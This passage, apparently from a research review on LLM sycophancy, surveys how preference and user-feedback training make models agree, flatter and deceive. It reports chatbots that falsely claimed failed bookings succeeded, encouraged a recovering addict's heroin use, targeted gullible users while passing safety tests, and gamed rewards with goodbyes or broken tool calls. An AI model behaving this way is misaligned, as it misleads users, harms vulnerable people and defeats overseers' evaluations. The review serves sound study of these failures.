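Correction therefore scored higher on most prompts, and the 30% to 40% figure is uncertain. The two sets of instructions may have changed the tone and length of the answers as well as the position they took, and tone and length may have affected the reward models' scores. Some of the listed prompts also contain a correct suggestion from the user, and one sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour, so agreeing in those cases isn't sycophancy.

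The researchers then tested whether the sign of the gap predicted how behaviour would change under best-of-N selection. This method samples N answers from a policy and returns the one with the highest score, without any further training. It has its own covariance formula:

change in share = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

Here U is an answer's rank, the share of the policy's answers that score no higher. Only the ranking matters. If 30% of answers agree with the user and all of them outscore every correction, the best of four is a correction only when all four are corrections, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%. It agrees the other 76% of the time, however small the gap in scores. RLHF at strength 4 also reaches 76% agreement when the gap is 0.5, but only 31% when the gap is 0.01.

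As predicted, sycophancy increased with N on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and decreased on the others. The researchers measured the gap using answers from a different model, so this result was not guaranteed. They also found that the same policy was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. That is weaker evidence for the theory, because the PPO version was a ready-made model that had probably learned from a different reward.

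The covariance result may also explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed findings. The covariance depends on the starting policy as well as the reward, and their best-of-N test started from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. Claude 2's reinforcement learning used a different policy and different prompts.

### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF policy, measured by KL divergence, while agreeing no more often than the starting policy did. The solution is unique, and its penalty is

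λ = max(0, (1/b) · log(m₁ / m₀))

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights, exp(b · r), of agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with scores of 1.0 and 0.5, λ is 0.5 at every optimisation strength. Both kinds of answer then score 0.5, and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty prevents an increase, but it leaves the starting policy's sycophancy in place.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single value for all prompts. This keeps agreement from rising on average, but agreement may still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They did not test either version. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman had reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal read from a model's activations.

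A penalty for agreeing with users' false beliefs requires a detector that recognises agreement. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, or training would penalise the model for agreeing with true ones. Recognising agreement is itself difficult, because users often imply their beliefs and an answer can endorse a belief by what it leaves out.

Training would also exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten in the same example. The missed answers make up 3% of the starting policy's output and keep their score of 1.0, while everything else scores 0.5. At strength 4 they grow to 19% of the output, and at strength 10 to 82%. A detector that catches 90% of agreeing answers before training can therefore miss nearly all of them afterwards.

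*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) trains a policy without a detector. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, each with a forecast of how the whole group will answer. The reward is higher for accurate forecasts and for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 60% of the group answers "true" when the typical forecast was 50%, each "true" answer receives log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and each "false" answer receives log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22.

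When the model was pressured on true/false questions, this training reduced its rate of changing answers from 23% to 4% and raised its accuracy from 80% to 93%. The training needed no answer key, but it used much more computing power than methods that do. It also only encourages a model to report what it already believes, so it can't correct a false belief that the model and the user share.

### More preference training

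If the covariance is positive, more optimisation should produce more sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed this with AI judges. They asked a language model to write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and opposite criteria for each. Some criteria rewarded agreement outright, such as those for social harmony, which favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each set.

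After 10 training steps, models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than models trained to promote the opposite values. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. It remained small even though the researchers had chosen values likely to encourage sycophancy. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

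In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in an ordinary training pipeline. They studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. When users objected to a correct answer, the model abandoned it 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. When the researchers varied the number of preference pairs, sycophancy followed a power law, and the full effect required at least 75,000 pairs.

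Yet the preference data did not favour agreement. Among preferred and rejected responses alike, about 6% of each agreed with the user's stance. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time, so a developer who checked this data for sycophancy would have found a bias against it.

The cause seems to have been the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the data, the preferred response always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. The larger model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, OLMo's sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy accounted for 76% of the variation in the result.

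This shows that a sycophantic reward can come from sources other than evaluators who favour agreement. DPO apparently learned to imitate whatever distinguished the larger model from the smaller one, including a habit that hardly appears in the training examples. The finding is consistent with the covariance result, which doesn't depend on where the reward came from.

More preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. OLMo-2 gave in to users' objections more often at each stage. Tülu 3 gave in most often after it had learned to imitate example answers, and DPO then reduced the rate. Blank and colleagues also found a slight fall at Tülu 3's DPO stage, but the rate more than doubled when they replaced its preference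 data with pairs from the two Qwen models.

Earlier research examined how far developers can optimise a policy against a reward model before the results get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, the relation between optimisation and the gold score changed smoothly with the size of the imitating model, so they could predict the highest gold score that each size would reach.

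*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) instead varies the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable improvement in the gold score increases linearly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Returns therefore diminish quickly, because the 500-fold increase in comparisons raises this square root by only 40%.

These experiments measure how closely a reward model matches the judgements it was trained to predict. If those judgements come from people who favour agreement, training it on more comparisons can reduce over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense without reducing sycophancy.

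### Larger models

Early studies suggested that sycophancy grows with model size. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions before RLHF, and that RLHF did not increase or remove this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models increased with size and increased further with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. But another test that year found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's models before instruction tuning.

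By contrast, the largest recent comparison found that larger instruction-tuned models gave in less often to pressure on factual questions. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on two-option questions, using prompts that pressed them to choose the wrong option. An expert's endorsement of the wrong option changed a correct answer 55% of the time, and a very unsure user's opinion did so 17% of the time. Instruction tuning usually helped models above 7 billion parameters resist the pressure, but it made some small models markedly more likely to give in.

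*Perturbation Probing* (2026) likewise reports that resistance to sycophancy grew with size in five Qwen models. The models came from three generations with different training, so size may not be the only cause.

Blank and colleagues found that larger models were often more sycophantic, the opposite of what De Marez and colleagues found. This is probably because De Marez and colleagues put the wrong claim in the prompt, before the model answered, whereas Blank and colleagues' users objected afterwards. Yao and colleagues used both tests on the same models, which had seven or eight billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the models followed an incorrect "I think the answer is X" on 12% to 52% of the questions they had otherwise answered correctly when the sentence came before their answer, and on 61% to 100% when it came after.

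Yao and colleagues conclude that deferring to claims in the prompt and giving in to a bare objection have different origins. Every model they tested already deferred to claims before instruction tuning, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Giving in to a bare objection came mostly from later training. Early studies that reached opposite conclusions about RLHF may therefore have been measuring different behaviours.

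A model's resistance to claims in the prompt comes mainly from confidence in its initial answer. The model changes that answer only if the pressure from the prompt exceeds its initial preference for the answer. De Marez and colleagues found that instruction tuning mostly strengthened this preference and did not detectably weaken the pressure relative to it. Greater confidence also makes a model less likely to change a wrong answer when a user tries to correct it. De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident might make it more sycophantic, though nobody has yet tested this.

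## Training on users' ratings in real and simulated products

Companies with popular chatbots can also train them on ratings from their users, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. These ratings cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the people the product is for. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this case for Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and their judgements may not reflect what ordinary users want.

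But users are also easier to please with a wrong answer. They wrote the prompt, so they may share its mistakes. They have a stake in the answer, so someone who has just described a business plan would rather hear that it is good. Nobody has told them to check facts before rating, and many asked because they didn't know the answer. In Coyne's terms, users have authority over whether a reply suited them but offer only weak evidence about whether it was true.

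Only about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot receive a heart. Han and colleagues count every other message as a negative example when training their reward model, even if the user was satisfied. Users also rate each answer on its own rather than against an alternative, so a heart may reflect their mood or an earlier reply. The lack of a comparison seems to be a fairly small problem. When the researchers split up the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data and trained a reward model on single responses, its accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 3%.

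Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When users give the ratings, the model has their messages and sometimes a stored memory of earlier conversations, so it can learn to treat different kinds of user differently.

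### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

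OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

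An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the combined reward scores a correction 0.25 points above an agreeing answer, and each of three changes narrows that lead by 0.1 points. If the starting policy agrees with the user 30% of the time and the optimisation strength is 10, the policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective agrees 3% of the time with none of the changes, 9% with one and 41% with all three. A developer who tested each change separately would see agreement rise by about five percentage points and might accept that.

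OpenAI's offline evaluations, which it runs on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and were mainly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

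The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. If the model had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people, that would have appeared as an improvement in the test. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against testing a model with the people who trained it, and the same reasoning applies to testing it with the kind of signal used to train it.

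*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about its sycophancy, apparently before the release. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts may be compatible, but the warning sounds much clearer in the newspaper's version.

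Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for volunteers. In the first of its two statements, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. The effect of that change depends largely on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, because the withdrawn version would have scored well on a measure of how often people come back.

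### How much the company's explanation establishes

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. To isolate the cause, it would have to train the same model with and without the thumbs-up reward, keep everything else the same and compare sycophancy. Neither statement reports such a comparison, though OpenAI may have made one privately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. They don't say how the teams established this.

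Their article also gives a reason to doubt that the new reward was the only cause. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them. The new reward can't explain that version's sycophancy, because OpenAI didn't introduce the reward until April. However, OpenAI described thumbs-up ratings in its first statement as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so the March version may have been trained on them in some other way.

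Votes on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena don't settle the question either. Voters like validation, but that doesn't establish what a model will learn from their votes. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly under a reward built from such votes, but Chandna and colleagues did not find this fall when they reran the experiment.

### A controlled test on Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to the one missing from OpenAI's account. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to a reward model that predicted hearts, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. They then randomly assigned real users to one of the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

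| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in hearts** | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| **Helpfulness score** | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| **Safety violations in tests** | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| **Responses containing "bye"** | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 1,280 per million prompts instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for this increase and just under 1% to 19% for the smaller increase. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but the same person may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

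The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Goodbyes probably attract hearts because satisfied users are leaving, but the reward model learned only the correlation. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

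Because only the weight differed, this is good evidence that training on user approval changed the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about correctness, which Han and colleagues did not measure. Their helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so the table shows users' approval rising while predicted annotator approval falls. Han and colleagues found that the reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so training on it could reward false answers, but nobody checked whether the new versions gave more of them.

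The fall in helpfulness also has two possible explanations. Users may like some things that annotators consider unhelpful, such as an early goodbye. Or, as Han and colleagues suggest, the third reward may have reduced the other two's influence on training. Adding an unrelated reward with the same weight would have distinguished between these explanations.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

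Williams and colleagues tested whether ratings could teach a chatbot much worse habits. Running the experiment with real people would be expensive and ethically difficult, so they had a language model play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training and at first behaved well in most of the situations.

The researchers trained the chatbot with an iterated form of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses individual examples labeled good or bad and doesn't need pairs. In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations. The researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth as good examples, in place of thumbs-up ratings, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They trained the chatbot on both sets, then repeated the process with the new version.

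| Situation | What the chatbot learned | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A user wants support for a harmful habit** | To encourage the habit | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| **A user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails** | To claim success or discourage the booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| **A user is unsure about a risky action** | To play down the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| **A user hints at a political view** | To agree, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

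Harm rose along with the simulated users' ratings. In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking a little heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it "a great idea". In another, a couple wanted to book a table at a restaurant whose reservation system was down. The chatbot received an error message with an instruction not to give false information, but it congratulated the couple on their successful booking.

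The user can't see the error message, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation failure, so a false report of success earns the better rating. Even a chatbot trained only to advise on risky actions lied consistently about bookings, and its average rating there rose from 2.91 before training to 7.68 after.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and the researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

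### When only two users in a hundred can be manipulated

Most people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first experiment with a mixed population. Some users rated encouragement highly, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot received a profile of each user. Profiles described users in the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and users in the second as independent.

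Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated, the chatbot learned to give them harmful advice and behaved well with everyone else. The researchers tested it with the same message from a restaurant owner about losing his temper, but varied his profile. The chatbot offered to explore the causes of his anger when he was described as receptive to feedback, but told him to yell at his staff and family more often when he was described as believing the chatbot was infallible.

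The ratings show why a chatbot would learn to target manipulable users. A chatbot trained only on manipulable users scored 8.61 with them and 1.42 with others. In a population with 2% manipulable users, it would average about 1.6, and no developer would release it. The chatbot trained on the mixed population scored 6.50 with manipulable users and 7.14 with the others, up from 4.30 and 6.79. Its overall average rose from 6.7 to 7.1. Only about a tenth of that increase came from the manipulable users, so a developer watching the average would have little reason to suspect manipulation.

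The profiles made these users unusually easy to identify. In later tests, where half of the users were manipulable, the researchers replaced the descriptions with weaker clues. The chatbot could identify manipulable users even from an arbitrary clue, such as a liking for red or blue. In the two hardest versions, the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the chatbot had to tell users apart by their next reply. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of those with others.

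The results of those tests may not hold in a population where manipulable users are rare. Judging by the ratings above, encouraging a harmful habit raises the rating by about 4.3 points if the user is manipulable and lowers it by about 5.4 otherwise. It raises the average rating only if the chance that the user is manipulable exceeds 5.4 / (4.3 + 5.4), or about 56%. If half of all users are manipulable, a slight clue that a particular user is one of them is enough to pass that threshold. If 2% are, the clue has to be about 61 times as common among manipulable users as among others. A profile that describes the user as gullible could be a strong enough clue, but a subtle difference in wording probably would not be.

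### Safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

The safety data improved the chatbot's test results. On a measure of sycophancy based on Sharma and colleagues' questions, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.14 and the one trained with safety data on the first situation scored 0.06. On a test of toxic language, they scored 0.12 and 0.04. A developer who relied on these tests would have thought the trained chatbot safer than the original, although it still encouraged harmful habits. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored 0.13 and 0.10 on the same tests, so they did not reveal its behaviour either.

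The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In the booking situation, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a pass to a film festival but was worried about the subtitles. After the tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. The judge could see the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception, but it still missed much of this behaviour.

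The judge removed most of the obviously bad conversations about harmful habits and political views, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. Much of this probably happens because the highest-rated conversations that pass the filter tend to be the ones closest to what the judge would remove, and training makes conversations like these more common.

Williams and colleagues also took a chatbot trained with users of whom 10% were manipulable and asked it to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes wrote that misleading the user would benefit them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", but caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer.

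### What the simulation leaves uncertain

Williams and colleagues built the weakness into their simulated users. Manipulable users rewarded encouragement, the booking tool consistently failed, and risky actions consistently turned out to be enjoyable. The researchers acknowledge that these features are somewhat unrealistic. Their experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a model with prior safety training to find and exploit such a weakness, but it can't show how many real users would reward the same advice.

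Real users also rate much less often than the simulated users, who rated every conversation. If 2% of a chatbot's users were manipulable and they left hearts as rarely as Meta's users do, a million messages would yield only about 20 hearts from them. A service with billions of messages might still collect enough to learn from, but a smaller one might not.

Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests that the training may contribute, but these platforms may also attract more vulnerable users, so the cases don't isolate its effect.

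### A coding assistant trained on users' reactions

A company can also infer approval from what users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on users' responses to the live product and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that in an A/B test this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

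Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor threw away examples in which Composer tried to use a tool, such as one for reading a file, but got the format wrong. Composer therefore began producing broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures, and the second by changing the reward for edits.

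Cursor explains the cause more specifically than OpenAI does. It identifies the rule that rewarded each behaviour and reports that changing the reward for edits stabilised how often Composer made them. But these faults came from how Cursor turned users' reactions into scores, not from users mistaking a broken tool call for good work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in a live product because people trying to finish a job will object. But users can only object to faults they notice. Whether an edit remains in the code is a better signal than an immediate thumbs-up because users have had time to find mistakes, but an edit with an undiscovered bug will also remain.

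## Giving evaluators critics, opponents and checkable answers

Developers can help evaluators find faults while they are still judging, whereas belief-aware training tries to correct mistaken feedback afterwards and hindsight feedback waits for the outcome. Researchers have given evaluators either a second model that argues the opposite case or a model-written list of errors. They have also trained models to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Such help should make persuasion less rewarding for the model, provided that evaluators can tell good help from bad.

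### One adviser or two opponents

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, on the theory that a false claim is easier to reject when someone has a reason to expose it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories from QuALITY. The evaluators, called judges in this literature, could not read the stories. In the baseline, called consultancy, a language model that could read the story argued for one of two answers while the judge questioned it. Its assigned answer was wrong half the time. In a debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Both formats allowed 900 words in total, so any advantage for debate could not come simply from giving judges more to read.

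| Judge's accuracy | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| **GPT-4-Turbo** | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Guessing would score 50%. The main test with people had 21 judges, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

To make the models more persuasive, the researchers had them write up to 32 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model thought most convincing. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell as advisers became more persuasive and rose as debaters did. Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let a be the share of right arguments that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong ones, which is the false positive rate. Because the adviser is right half the time,

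adviser's win rate = (a + f) / 2

judge's accuracy = (a + 1 − f) / 2

An adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time and always wins leaves the judge at 50% accuracy. Anything that makes the adviser more persuasive lowers accuracy if it helps wrong answers more than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for right answers and so had more to gain on wrong ones. In a debate only one side can win, so extra skill changes the judge's accuracy only if it helps one side more than the other. In these debates it gave more help to the side with the right answer.

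That advantage depended on quotations from the story, which a tool marked as verified if they matched the text exactly. When the researchers removed the quotations and left only arguments, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, so the arguments mostly helped the debater with the wrong answer.

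People's mistakes also stemmed from missing or weak evidence. In 74% of the consultancies they misjudged, they had failed to draw out a passage the adviser was withholding. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to win debates, again with the story hidden from the judge. The reward was the confidence of a GPT-4-Turbo judge tuned on human verdicts. Debate training made the judge four percentage points more accurate, while training single advisers brought no improvement. Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. Their success carried over almost perfectly to a different judge, GPT-4o. The advisers' success carried over only partly, which suggests that they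 had learned tricks specific to the judge that rewarded them.

Most of the benefit of debate came from having both cases to compare, and rebuttal seems to have mattered little. Judges were right 68% of the time with a single adviser, 75% when they read two advisers side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's case, and 77% with a debate.

### Debate without a hidden text

Debaters in these experiments were useful partly because they could quote a story that the judge couldn't read. The baseline also made debate look more effective, because it used an assistant that was assigned the wrong answer half the time, unlike real assistants. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies with a tougher baseline, in which people consulted a frontier model that argued for its own answer. Groups with extra assistance did no better overall, and the researchers knew of no published method that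 had beaten this baseline with human judges and a modern frontier model.

A model that is usually right is a hard baseline to beat. Assistance would have more to contribute if training had taught the model to argue convincingly for its mistakes, so the result doesn't settle whether debate would help in the cases that matter most here.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and the judges were people with no expertise in the subject. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

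The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the comparison between groups is weaker. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, in which case the final figures differ by little more than one standard error. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. AI judges can still be more accurate than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated particular people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

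### Critics that find errors and invent them

A critic reads an answer and lists its flaws, which is a simpler job than a debater's. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT to do this for code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

The researchers trained the critic with RLHF. An evaluator who can't find a bug may also be unable to tell whether a complaint about one is true, so the critic could earn a high reward for complaints that only sound expert. To reduce this risk, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and record them. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one fault that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on automated tests.

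CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. For errors ChatGPT had made itself, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims tends to catch more real bugs but also to invent more. Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted or edited them as they saw fit. They wrote much more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary problems than CriticGPT did.

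The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one evaluator had already rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, they asked people to re-rate the data with the critique, and these people lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second evaluator gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If the critic had flagged a quarter of all answers, that 24% would be 6% of the total. Some people may also have lowered the rating because the critique persuaded them. The result shows that a critic can direct attention to doubtful answers, but McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected judgements. They warn that critics may have consistent biases of their own, which would give the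 policy something new to exploit.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps an AI judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, cutting the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points without making it reject many more right answers.

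In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution much less often when it had a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check for both problems before relying on a critic. Rebuttals again made no measurable difference.

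### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make errors easier to find by changing how the model writes. A large model, the prover, solves grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how correct each solution looks. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or misleading. Each round of training has two stages:

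1. The verifier starts afresh and learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and those of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning against this verifier. In the helpful role it earns most for solutions that are right and convincing, and in the misleading role for solutions that are wrong and convincing.

A solution that scores below the average for its problem receives a reward of −1, whichever prover wrote it. Otherwise, the size of the reward is the gap between the solution's score and the average. The reward is positive if the helpful prover wrote a correct solution or the misleading prover wrote an incorrect one, and negative if not. The misleading prover therefore supplies the next verifier with difficult examples, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that a small model can distinguish from convincing incorrect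 ones.

Ideally, the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions (completeness), and no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised game where the verifier moves first, the equilibria are exactly the outcomes that meet both conditions, but real training has no such guarantee.

To test whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They began with a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers stayed correct. Contractors judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those from the starting model.

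This complicates a reassuring result from the control experiment in Wen and colleagues' study, where rewarding the model for programs that passed every test made evaluators' confidence more accurate. Rewarding correctness removes the incentive to mislead but does not encourage readability.

Over successive rounds of the prover-verifier game, contractors became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct much more often. Contractors became worse at judging the misleading prover's solutions, but that finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

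The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, which the researchers call a "legibility tax". Training worked with a verifier that had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable with one ten times smaller than that. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

Both stages also need an answer key, so the method can only train a model to write readable solutions using problems with known answers. The researchers did not test whether the model's solutions to other problems would also be readable.

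*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) takes up a suggestion from Kirchner and colleagues. One model solves the problem and stays fixed during training. A second model learns to rewrite the first model's solution in a form that a verifier can check. The solutions became easier to follow without losing accuracy, but people have not yet tested them.

### When the evaluator is a model

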